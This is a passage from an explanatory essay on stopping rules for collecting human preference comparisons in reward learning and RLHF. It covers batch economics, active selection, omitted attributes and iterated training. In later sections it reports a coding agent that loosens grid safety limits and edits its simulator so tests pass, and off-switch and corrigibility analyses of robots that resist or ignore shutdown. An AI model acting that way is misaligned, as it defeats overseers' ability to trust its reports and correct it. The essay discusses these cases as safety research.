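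Collection does end if the developer stops once the next comparison is worth less than it costs. Suppose an improvement of 1σ is worth $1 million to the developer and actual performance rises as fast as the limit. At $5 per comparison, the developer should stop after about 42,000 comparisons, when the limit is 4.76σ. At $1, the developer should stop after about 197,000, when the limit is 5.08σ. Both prices are consistent with Lambert's estimate that a human comparison in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10.

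Fixing the divergence budget also limits how much the average reward can improve. With a budget of 8, even complete knowledge of people's preferences can't raise it by more than 4σ. The developer can then treat the budget as part of the decision, instead of trying to learn enough about preferences for any amount of optimisation.

### Collecting in batches

A developer doesn't know σ, *p* or the value of a typical improvement in advance, but can use the results so far to estimate the returns. The following procedure combines the findings above, though none of these studies tested it as a whole.

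1. Choose the optimisation method and fix the divergence budget.
2. Collect a first batch of several thousand comparisons, fit the reward model, and train the policy up to the budget, saving versions along the way.
3. Ask people to compare the saved versions with the original model on new prompts, and keep the best one. Then measure its gain with a second set of fresh judgements.
4. After repeating this for a few dataset sizes, fit a curve such as *a* + *b*√log *M* and predict the gain from the next batch.
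5. If that gain is worth less than the batch would cost, including training and evaluation, stop. Otherwise collect the batch, retrain on all the data and return to step 3.

Step 3 uses one set of judgements to choose a version and another to evaluate it, because the version that looks best in the first set does so partly by luck. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which also covers collecting feedback during training, similarly used 1,000 prompts to choose between versions and another 1,000 for the final evaluation.

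Suppose the developer measures how often people prefer the new model to the original one, and the fitted curve has *b* = 20 percentage points. Each point is worth $50,000 and each comparison costs $5.

| Comparisons so far | Next batch | Predicted gain | Value of gain | Price of labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.2 points | $112,000 | $50,000 | Collect |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 2.2 points | $108,000 | $100,000 | Collect |
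| 40,000 | 40,000 | 2.1 points | $105,000 | $200,000 | Stop |

Each doubling of the data adds about two points and doubles the price. A smaller fourth batch wouldn't be worthwhile either, because after 40,000 comparisons the next comparison is worth only about $3.84.

The cost of evaluation can change when to stop. With 1,000 judgements, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 3 points, which is larger than the gain from a whole batch. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 10,000 judgements, or $50,000 at the same price. The second batch in the table is worth only $8,000 more than its labels cost, so paying for that evaluation would be reason enough to stop at 20,000 comparisons. Doubling the size of each batch keeps the gains large enough to measure, and fitting one curve to all the results uses the judgements better than comparing only the last two.

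Small first batches can also be misleading. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B to summarise online posts, using human comparisons at an estimated $1.30 each. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries.

| Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 76 | 33% |
| 230 | 20% |
| 769 | 28% |
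| 3,000 | 31% |
| 6,000 | 42% |
| 8,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | 53% |

A developer who stopped at the first batch that failed to help would have stopped after 76 comparisons, with a worse model than the original. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a little training damages an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it. Myopic rules have the same weakness in interviews where the first answer is worthless but several together are valuable. At the other end of the table, going from 8,000 to 10,000 comparisons added 7 points, and the next 2,000 added only 1. Each figure is an average of two training runs, so one flat batch is weak evidence that the improvement has ended.

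The fresh judgements in step 3 should come from people, because a policy can learn to score well with the judge that trained it. In some experiments in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same AI judge for training and evaluation. With the weakest judge, trained policies often won over 90% of comparisons while their scores on standard tests of general ability fell by more than 10 percentage points. The evaluation should therefore include such tests as well as preferences. Neither would reveal a missing attribute that both the judges and the tests overlook.

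The quality of the data matters as much as its quantity. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, training on human preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments made all three language models worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that combining almost all the popular public preference datasets still gave a worse reward model than its own curated mixture. A curve fitted to data from one source therefore can't predict the returns from another.

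The next dollar may also be better spent on a cheaper source of comparisons. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, AI-generated comparisons cost one or two cents each, and a few hundred dollars' worth gave most of the available improvement. After that, results levelled off or declined. Human data matched the AI-generated data on general helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three language models. It never did so on summaries. Because an AI judge decided the winners, these results may favour the AI-generated data.

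Contracts can prevent a developer from stopping at the right time. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a supplier delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The developers use the early batches partly to improve the instructions, and hope to see a better model by week four or five. If they don't, they may still have to accept the remaining batches. A developer who wants to use a stopping rule should negotiate the right to end the contract between batches.

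### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can also try to get more from each comparison. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models respond to each prompt. A set of small reward models predicted the quality of each response and estimated the uncertainty of that prediction. A program used these predictions to choose two responses, an AI judge labelled them, and the researchers trained the reward models on the new labels before the next batch.

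The researchers compared several ways of choosing the pair. Two new methods are designed to pick responses that differ greatly in quality. DRTS makes two random draws of plausible rewards from the predictions, then pairs the best response in one draw with the worst in the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other. The table shows how much each method improved a language model trained with DPO, averaged over four tests, and a reward model trained on the same data.

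| How the program chose pairs | Improvement in language model | Improvement in reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large difference (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large difference (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |

With the two new methods, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better language model than 60,000 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection. So the number of comparisons needed depends on what the developer trains with them, even when the prompts are the same.

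These results seem to contradict Zhao and Jun, whose method concentrates on nearly tied pairs, because the two methods have different goals. Zhao and Jun's method has to get every pair right, while Melikidze and colleagues want examples that teach a model to write better responses. A clear contrast between a good and a bad answer does this more reliably than two similar answers.

The savings are in labels, not computing, so having 30 models answer every prompt may be worthwhile when each label costs several dollars, but perhaps not when a label from an AI judge costs less than a cent.

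Active selection also doesn't always help. Oh and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters using a method that selects uncertain prompts, then response pairs with a large predicted difference. It gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. All the candidate responses came from the model in training, so they probably differed less than responses from 30 models would, leaving less to gain from careful selection. The method's clearest benefit was preventing some severe losses of general ability in the weakest model.

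Under the scaling formula, better selection changes the quality of the result more than it changes when to stop. Suppose each selected comparison is as informative as six random ones and costs $5, and 1σ is again worth $1 million. The developer should then stop after about 39,000 comparisons instead of 42,000, but the limit at that point is 5.11σ instead of 4.76σ. Matching the earlier limit of 4.76σ takes only 7,000 selected comparisons.

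## Why a stopping rule can report certainty and be wrong

An analyst calculates expected loss by averaging over the preferences the model allows. If the model omits something the user cares about, or is wrong about how answers reflect preferences, the calculation omits the resulting loss too. The expected loss can then fall to zero while the user's real loss stays large. More answers of the same kind make the analyst more confident without correcting the error.

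### A third attribute that nobody asked about

In the example with A, B and C, a user who says that *w* is at least 0.5 gets A, with an expected loss of 0.0036. Suppose the options also differ on a third attribute, such as noise, which the analyst left out. It has 30% of the user's total weight, and the first two attributes share the other 70% in the proportions *w* and 1 − *w*. The true value of an option is then

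0.7 × (value in the two-attribute model) + 0.3 × (score on the third attribute).

For a user with *w* = 0.75, the results are:

| Option | Value in the two-attribute model | Score on the third attribute | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.725 | 0 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 |

The user loses 0.15 by getting A, more than 40 times the expected loss that the analyst calculated. (C is worth at most 0.51, whatever it scores on the third attribute.)

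Learning more about *w* would not help. Even at *w* = 1, A is worth only 0.63, so B is better for everyone who gives the third attribute this much weight. An analyst who found that *w* was exactly 0.75 would calculate an expected loss of zero for A and still be wrong. The user's answers would not reveal the problem either, because a standard gamble that varies only the first two attributes has the same answer whether or not the user cares about the third, so every answer fits the model.

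A smaller weight can also change the choice. For this user, B becomes the better option once the third attribute has about 14% of the total weight. But if A and B had the same score on that attribute, leaving it out would do no harm when choosing between them.

Asking the user to compare A and B directly, with all their features visible, could expose the mistake, but an analyst who allows for random errors may dismiss the answer. Suppose the analyst assumes that answers are 80% accurate. The user says that *w* is at least 0.5, that it is at least 0.7, and that B is better than A. All three answers are true, but in the two-attribute model the last one means *w* is below 4/7. The analyst calculates a 63% chance that the user chose B by mistake, and still recommends A.

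*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar failure in AI systems that modify themselves. A system might discard a concept such as consent because it seems unnecessary for earning reward. It would then treat people's corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper offers this as theory and does not claim confirmation in deployed systems.

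In simulations, the wrong model can produce false certainty. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, had programs learn a reward function by asking a simulated designer 20 questions. The situations had 20 features, and the true reward also depended on combinations of features. A program that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of the features ended with little uncertainty about the reward but had high regret in new situations. Programs that allowed for combinations did much better, even though their questions used only weighted sums.

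### When the options can change to exploit the omission

With three fixed options, the damage from a missing attribute depends on how the options happen to score on it. Optimisation can make the damage much larger by worsening the missing attribute to improve the others.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they tell the system to optimise only those two.

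Suppose the system starts with scores of 2 each for revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 17.6. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises the measured objective throughout, but the total peaks at 20, when all four scores are 5. If the system continues until revenue and engagement have all the resources, they reach about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1.

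Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. They also show that the user's utility can fall without limit if, roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute can become bad enough. The designers cannot avoid this by choosing a different incomplete set of attributes.

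The theorem assumes that the attributes compete for the same resources. If the system could hold diversity and well-being constant, every gain in the measured objective would be a real gain, but it is hard to hold attributes constant when nobody has listed them.

### Answers that shift with the way of asking

A model can include every attribute and still misinterpret the answers, because the way of asking can push them all in the same direction.

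Lenert, Cher and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with healthy volunteers (*The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations*, 1998). The volunteers valued life with symptoms of Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder, using two computer programs that differed only in their search procedure. One used titration, which changes the value in the question in small steps until the person is indifferent. The other used a "ping-pong" search, which alternates between high and low values.

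Average utilities were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration. They also depended on whether the question was a standard gamble or a time trade-off, which asks how much of their life people would give up to be healthy. Together, the search procedure and the type of question changed the average utility of the same condition by as much as 0.28. The search procedure still had an effect when the volunteers repeated the test in the second and third weeks, and their answers did not converge on a single value. Lenert and colleagues concluded that the interview heavily influences people's utilities and may even create them.

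Suppose a similar effect makes a user's *w* come out at 0.50 with a ping-pong search and 0.62 with titration. The first figure favours B and the second A. If the analyst uses only titration, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 100 measurements narrow the estimate to 0.62 ± 0.02. The analyst calculates that the chance of *w* being below 4/7 is less than one in a million. But if 0.50 is the right figure, the user still loses 0.05 by getting A.

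If neither figure is more correct than the other, the user's regret has no exact value. The analyst can still treat every value from 0.50 to 0.62 as possible. B then has the smaller maximum regret, 0.034 compared with 0.05 for A. More titration would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the difference between the two methods.

A shorter interview may be more biased than a longer one. *Utility Elicitation Using Single-Item Questions Compared with a Computerized Interview* (2001) found an average utility of 0.90 with single questions and 0.80 with a longer computer interview, taken one to two weeks apart. A utility of 1.0 in a standard gamble means that the person would accept no risk to escape the condition. More than 90% of the people who gave that answer to the single question had a lower utility in the computer interview. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.54,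 so subtracting 0.10 from everyone's single-question answer would not have made them agree.

A stopping rule can also influence the answers. *Time trade-off*, a review of these interview methods, notes that in titration the number of questions depends on the person's answers. People may notice this and answer strategically to finish sooner. The earlier argument that checking whether to stop does not distort a correct posterior assumes that people do not answer strategically. The review also cites evidence that the value in the first question pulls later answers towards it.

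The same kind of bias could affect the comparisons used to train a reward model. If people tended to choose the first response, and a developer always put one model's responses first, collecting more comparisons would make the reward model more confident without correcting the bias.

### Optimisation that finds the mistakes

A reward model can have a low average error and still be unsafe to optimise, because optimisation may select a response that the model scores wrongly. Suppose the reward model gives its highest score to a bad type of response that makes up one in 10,000 of a language model's outputs, and scores everything else correctly. A test on 1,000 random responses has a 90% chance of including none of the bad ones. But if the developer generates 10,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that it is bad.

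*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Many outages happen because the grid shuts parts of itself down when sensors detect danger, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its reward increases, but so does the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could add a rule against this trick, but they could not list every other trick in advance.

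Marklund and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much information a fixed reward function must contain before a highly capable agent can safely optimise it. They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts at random, such as a robot with an untrained neural network, achieves little and does little damage. An agent that skilfully pursues an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world in ways that are terrible for people. The safety threshold, *V*, lies between the results of these two. The limit is

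information in bits ≥ (1/*p*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*v*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *v*))].

Here *v* is slightly above the average true reward from skilfully pursuing an arbitrary objective, and *p* is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. A small *p* increases the requirement because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible, so the reward function has to identify enough safe outcomes for at least one to be available.

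Suppose *V* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.001. The expression in square brackets is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the reward function needs at least 4 million bits. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so the developer needs at least 4 million comparisons, even if people never make mistakes. If *p* is one in a billion, the minimum is 4 billion.

These numbers depend on the strong assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. In the additive model, by contrast, a few weights determine the value of every option. A second version of the theorem allows outcomes in known groups to share the same reward, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information required would still be enormous, because outcomes in the same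 group would often be possible or impossible together. A reward model that had learned general principles could need much less information, so 4 million is not an estimate for any real system.

They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information can help if the agent optimises weakly enough. For any number of bits, there is some reward function and some limit on optimisation that give better results than acting without information. This supports fixing the divergence budget before deciding how much feedback is enough, although the theorem does not show how to find the right budget.

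### Deference that ends when learning ends

A similar calculation can determine whether an AI system lets people overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot that is unsure what a person wants can disable its off switch or leave it working. A rational person switches the robot off only when that is better for them, so a robot trying to serve that person's preferences gains by leaving the switch working.

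Suppose an action is worth either 1 or −1 to the person, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is good, acting without asking is worth 0.2 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6, because they will switch the robot off if the action is bad. The gain of 0.4 is the value of the information in their decision. When the estimate is 99%, the gain is only 0.01, so even a small loss from waiting can outweigh it.

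If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, the robot does better by acting alone once it is more than 90% sure. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same pattern, in which a robot that is too certain of what people want, and knows them to be irrational, has less incentive to let them switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where people and the AI may have different information, and proves that an AI that observes everything the person observes has no incentive to defer.

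Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the resulting difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. If an AI defers to people only because they know something it does not, it can do even better by learning what they know and then acting alone. If it has learned the wrong preferences, it then has no reason to accept correction. It may even resist being switched off before it finishes learning, because it expects to achieve more afterward.

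Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that considers only three possibilities: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. If people try to stop it from making blue paperclips, it can ask for their favourite colour and make red ones instead. It can't learn from any answer that people don't want the world filled with office supplies. Yudkowsky says in the same article that such an AI stops looking for evidence when "information value has dropped below cost of information". Analysts use the same stopping rule for interviews.

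*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programming error can make a robot certain of the wrong action. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function has the wrong sign on the θ term and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty robot then prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so the person's orders have no value to it as information, and it ignores an order to shut down.

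The faulty robot meets θ = 1 in 5% of games and loses 50 each time. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is about −1. If the programmers make the robot obey shutdown orders without calculating whether it should, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1, and a faulty one shuts down and earns 0, so the average is 0.9. This rule resembles the earlier treatment of permission as a limit on an assistant's options. The rule fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where the person could shut it down.

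### Does a broad prior keep questions valuable?

Stuart Russell replied to Yudkowsky that an AI would become certain of a very bad objective only if its prior ruled out the correct one. An AI with a broad prior would remain uncertain, so it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

The three-option example partly supports him. Suppose the analyst assigns a 10% probability to the third attribute mattering as described above. After the user says that *w* is at least 0.5, A's expected loss is 0.0185 instead of 0.0036. A question that reveals whether the third attribute matters is worth 0.015, so the analyst should ask it if each question costs 0.01. But if the analyst assigns a probability of 5%, the question is worth only 0.0076, and the interview ends. The analyst can therefore stop too early even with a prior that includes the truth, if that prior gives the truth too little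 probability.

The analyst also needs a suitable question to ask. If the analyst can ask only about *w*, even learning it exactly is worth 0.0077, less than the cost of one question, so the interview ends with an expected loss of 0.0185. The broad prior has not improved the choice, but the analyst now knows that the choice is uncertain. Yudkowsky makes the related point that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to resolve its remaining doubts, which may be long before it is certain.

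*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an AI that learns by watching people can remain unsure of their goals. If someone's best action under their true goal would also be best under a different goal, the AI cannot become certain of the true one by seeing them take that action. For example, watching someone walk to a shop that sells milk and newspapers does not reveal which they want.

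*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied how a robot's model affects whether it follows orders. Robots whose models lacked features that people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than robots that always obeyed. This is evidence for using a broader model, but extra features help with an omission only if they include the missing feature.

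Carey argues that designers cannot make the prior broad enough to cover everything. Calculating with every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable, so designers have to use approximations, which can contain mistakes. Even 20 features that a user might or might not care about give more than a million combinations, before considering how much the user cares about each one.

Russell adds that the prior may not need to contain the exact truth. If the AI optimises a utility function that is 0.1% different from the true one, people should still get at least 99.9% of the value. This kind of guarantee holds if the error is small for every policy. If each policy's modelled value is within ε of its true value, choosing the policy with the highest modelled value loses at most 2ε.

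An error that looks small can be large compared with the average reward any policy can achieve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case where an agent has to pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 but is possible only once every 100 steps, for an average of 1 per step. Suppose also that the reward function is correct except that it gives 5 per step for staying in the intermediate state. That error is only 5% of the reward for the goal, but the agent stays in the intermediate state and never reaches the goal.

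Astral Codex Ten suggests that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The same thing happens in an ordinary interview if the analyst leaves out one attribute and never asks a question outside the model.

### Checks before stopping

An analyst who wants to find these errors needs evidence that the model did not take for granted.

The analyst can test the model by using it to predict answers that were set aside. If it predicts them badly, the user may be making mistakes or the model may be wrong. Repeating some questions can help distinguish the two. Suppose the model predicts 80% of the answers correctly. If independent random mistakes explain the other 20%, the user should give the same answer twice only 68% of the time (both answers are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time). If the user gives the same answer 95%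 of the time, the model is probably missing something, although people may also remember what they said before.

Good predictions are less informative when all the questions are alike. In the example with the third attribute, the two-attribute model would predict the answer to every standard gamble correctly. Similarly, a model fitted to titration answers would predict further titration answers, so the analyst should hold out answers to a different kind of question to test the model.

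Carey gives a more extreme case. A robot follows a person's orders for a while and checks whether its model predicted them. It cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action. It sees the person repeatedly choose that action, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then performs the bad version every time.

**An open question can reveal what the earlier questions left out.** In the three-option example, discovering the third attribute saves the user 0.15. If the burden of an open question is 0.01, it is worth asking when it has at least a 7% chance of revealing such an attribute. The analyst then has to add the attribute to the model and ask about its weight. This check fails if the user does not think of the attribute or does not know that the options differ on it.

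Showing people the chosen behaviour itself can help, because a user who sees everything about A and B may notice the noise even if they couldn't have named it as an attribute beforehand. Mindermann and colleagues designed their questions so that a person could answer them by looking at the behaviour each reward function would produce. A robot can also use people's reactions to check its model. Milli and colleagues found that a robot that acts on the preferences that best explain its orders should almost always obey the first order. If it would disobey that order, its model is probably missing a feature.

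People can judge only what they see. In an example from Mindermann and colleagues, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her shopping assistant until it picks the best flight on the list, a $7 daytime flight with no stops. She never tells it to avoid overnight flights, because it has never wrongly chosen one. From the next list, it buys a cheap overnight flight, a problem that checking the first choice could not have revealed.

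Rare failures are also easy to miss. Even if people approve all 300 randomly selected examples, the failure rate could still be 1%. The grid operators in Marklund and colleagues' example might approve every report they saw, because the reports would show successful tests and fewer outages. They would also need to see the changes to the safety limits and the simulator.

An analyst can test the model behind a stopping rule by comparing the loss it predicts with the loss observed. Under the two-attribute model, one in seven users who receive A after saying that *w* is at least 0.5 would be better off with B. If the analyst shows 70 of these users both options in full, about 10 should prefer B. If 40 do, the model is wrong. This test can still miss a serious error that affects only a few people, because it averages over users.

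The observed loss must also come from outside the model. In the prenatal study, Chajewska and colleagues calculated the actual losses from the women's recorded utilities and the same list of outcomes as for the predicted losses. If the list omitted something important, or the original interviews had biased the utilities, the predicted and actual losses would contain the same error. Asking the women later whether they would choose the same again could have provided separate evidence, though their answers would partly reflect how the pregnancy turned out. Those answers would also have come too late to change the women's choices and could only have improved the model for later patients.

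## Resuming questions after optimisation has begun

In the interview about A, B and C, the options exist before the first question. But when a developer collects comparisons, stops and then trains a policy, the training produces responses that nobody has compared. A question that was worthless when the developer stopped can therefore become worth asking.

### New options make old questions valuable

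Suppose a user has said that *w* is at least 4/7, which makes A the best of the three options and every further question about *w* worthless. Then a new option, G, appears. It scores 0.95 on attribute 1 and 0 on attribute 2, so it is worth 0.95*w* and beats A if *w* is above 0.8. Over the remaining weights, A averages 0.750 and G averages 0.746, so the analyst would still choose A. But asking whether *w* is at least 0.8 is now worth 0.0117. If a question costs 0.01, the analyst should resume the interview, even though the user's preferences have not changed.

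A new option can also make another attribute matter. If A, B and C are equally noisy, nobody needs to ask about noise until a louder option appears. Training a language model can have this effect by making its responses longer, a common form of over-optimisation according to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). If the original model's responses are all about the same length, comparisons between them reveal almost nothing about whether people want longer ones.

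### How the data lose coverage

Coverage is how well the comparisons represent the responses that matter for the policy. Suppose one in 10,000 of the original model's responses cites an invented source, and the developer collects 10,000 comparisons between its responses. Only about two will pair a response that cites an invented source with one that doesn't. If the reward model scores invented sources highly, training might raise their share to half of all responses. That takes a divergence of only 3.9, so a budget of 5 would not prevent it.

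If the developer now collects 1,000 comparisons from the trained policy, about 500 will be between the two kinds of response. Getting 500 of these from the original model would take 2.5 million comparisons.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by how much the features of responses vary under each policy. The only feature here is whether a response has an invented source. Its variance is 0.0001 under the original policy and 0.25 under the new one. This is a 2,500-fold increase, which matches the ratio of 2.5 million comparisons to 1,000.

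DPO can be run in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, people compare them, and the developer updates the policy. In one analysis of this method, if the batches are large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch covers the relevant responses better and provides more useful information for the next update.

Let *C* be the worst coverage ratio the original policy could have, *R* a limit on how far its weights are from the best ones, and ε the acceptable error in the weights. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers of comparisons required are

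- *C*/ε² if they all come from the original policy, in the worst case
- the larger of *R*²/ε² and *C* × log(*R*/ε) if they come from the current policy.

With *C* = 10,000, *R* = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 1 million comparisons versus about 39,000. The developer still needs a first batch of about *C* comparisons, because new rounds cannot help until the policy has learned something from the original responses.

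The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy's probabilities depend on a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes that some set of weights gives the best policy exactly, that this policy's responses vary in every feature, and that coverage worsens with distance in a fairly regular way. Language models don't meet these conditions exactly, but in Kim and colleagues' experiments, DPO with fresh comparisons also did better than DPO with a fixed dataset and kept improving from round to round. More rounds don't correct a biased judge, because the policy converges on the judge's preferences.

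Under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more comparisons in the early rounds, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the developer wants precision. They also describe a method that needs only two rounds, in which half of each batch comes from a fixed set of prompts and responses that covers the features evenly. The number of comparisons then depends on the number of features instead of on *C*, but the developer has to work out a suitable set of responses for every prompt.

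Finally, the KL penalty should always measure movement from the original policy. Suppose the original policy gives two responses equal probability, the better one's reward is higher by 1, and the penalty strength τ is 1. The best policy then gives the better response 73% of the time. If the penalty instead measures movement from the previous round's policy, that share reaches 99.3% after five rounds and keeps rising towards 100%.

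### Choosing which new responses to compare

Drawing comparisons from the current policy is not always enough. Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some existing methods keep asking questions that don't help improve the policy.

One of these methods favours responses that might be much better than a fixed baseline, and draws both responses in each pair from the current policy. Suppose response X is worth 1, Y and Z are worth 0, and the baseline mostly gives X. If the first comparison is between Y and Z, there is still no data on how either compares with X. Both might therefore be much better than the baseline, so the method favours them and almost never produces X. It then keeps comparing Y with Z. With a probability of at least 16%, this lasts for at least ½e^(*r*/β) rounds, where *r* is the highest possible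 reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If *r* is ten times β, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Always comparing a new response with one from the original model can also fail. If the original model nearly always gives a response worth 0, a response worth 3 beats it 95% of the time and one worth 5 beats it 99% of the time, so these comparisons barely distinguish the two better responses. In a direct comparison, people would choose the response worth 5 over the one worth 3 88% of the time.

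Li and Yan's solution is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and use the latest policy as the baseline when deciding what to explore next. As in Lindner and colleagues' work with robots, the aim is to learn about the reward differences that affect the choice of policy. The total regret after *T* comparisons grows roughly as *T*^((β+1)/(β+2)), so the average regret per comparison falls. With β = 0.1, halving the average takes about 4.3 times as many comparisons.

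This result assumes Bradley–Terry choices, a finite list of responses and no prompts. It also assumes that the original policy does not make strongly preferred responses too rare. The bound on regret grows as a power of the number of possible responses, which is so large for a language model that the bound gives no useful estimate. Li and Yan did not test the method in experiments.

### Four rounds of feedback and training

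Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds on a small scale. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters, using reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of people and supplied the true reward. Each round had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model labelled them.
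2. The researchers trained a new small reward model.
3. They trained a policy against it by reinforcement learning for 6,000 steps.

The experiments ran for four rounds, usually with eight random seeds per method. In the first round, the true reward fell sharply and became negative once the divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence if each round started from the original model. The small reward models' scores also moved closer to the true reward. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

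The researchers varied three choices between rounds.

| Choice | What worked best | Results of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | All of them, from every round | Using only the latest 1,000, or 1,000 sampled from all rounds, gave smaller gains |
| Which reward model to optimise | The latest one was good enough | Combining it with earlier ones gave little or no improvement with the smaller models |
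| Which policy to start from | The original model | Continuing from the last policy often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation |

The policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement, but could not recover the worst runs. With the larger reward models, combining models from several rounds gave results close to those from training on all the comparisons.

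By the fourth round, training on all the data had the obvious advantage of using 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. The version trained on only the latest 1,000 is a better test of coverage. It had no more data than the first round and also started from the original model, yet it did much better and avoided the collapse. This suggests that the newer comparisons were more useful than the original ones. Wolf and colleagues did not test collecting all 4,000 at the start, so the experiment doesn't show how much a developer gains by spreading a fixed number of comparisons over several rounds.

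The gains may also be smaller for a developer who starts with more data. Wolf and colleagues' first round had only 1,000 comparisons, about half the number Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. Three rounds is therefore not a general rule for when to stop.

Wolf and colleagues mention a more general condition called performative stability. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it, labelling the new responses and retraining would reproduce the same reward model, so more rounds would change nothing. Repeated rounds may never reach this point, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. A stable reward model can also be wrong about responses that the policy never gives. For example, a policy that produces only Y and Z would never generate the comparisons needed to discover X.

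### Postponing questions until they matter

A system that can ask questions while it acts doesn't need separate rounds for asking and acting. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, argues for such systems. In reward learning, a system first learns what a person wants and then acts on it. In assistance, the system treats the person as part of its environment and can ask questions at any stage.

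Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, wait for Alice, ask which filling she wants and finish the pie. A system that has to learn the whole reward before acting can't make this plan.

Suppose the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 1, and the wrong one is worth 0. Guessing is worth about 0.33. If waiting for Alice before starting makes dinner late and subtracts 0.3, that plan is worth 0.7. If making the crust first reduces the penalty to 0.05, that plan is worth 0.95.

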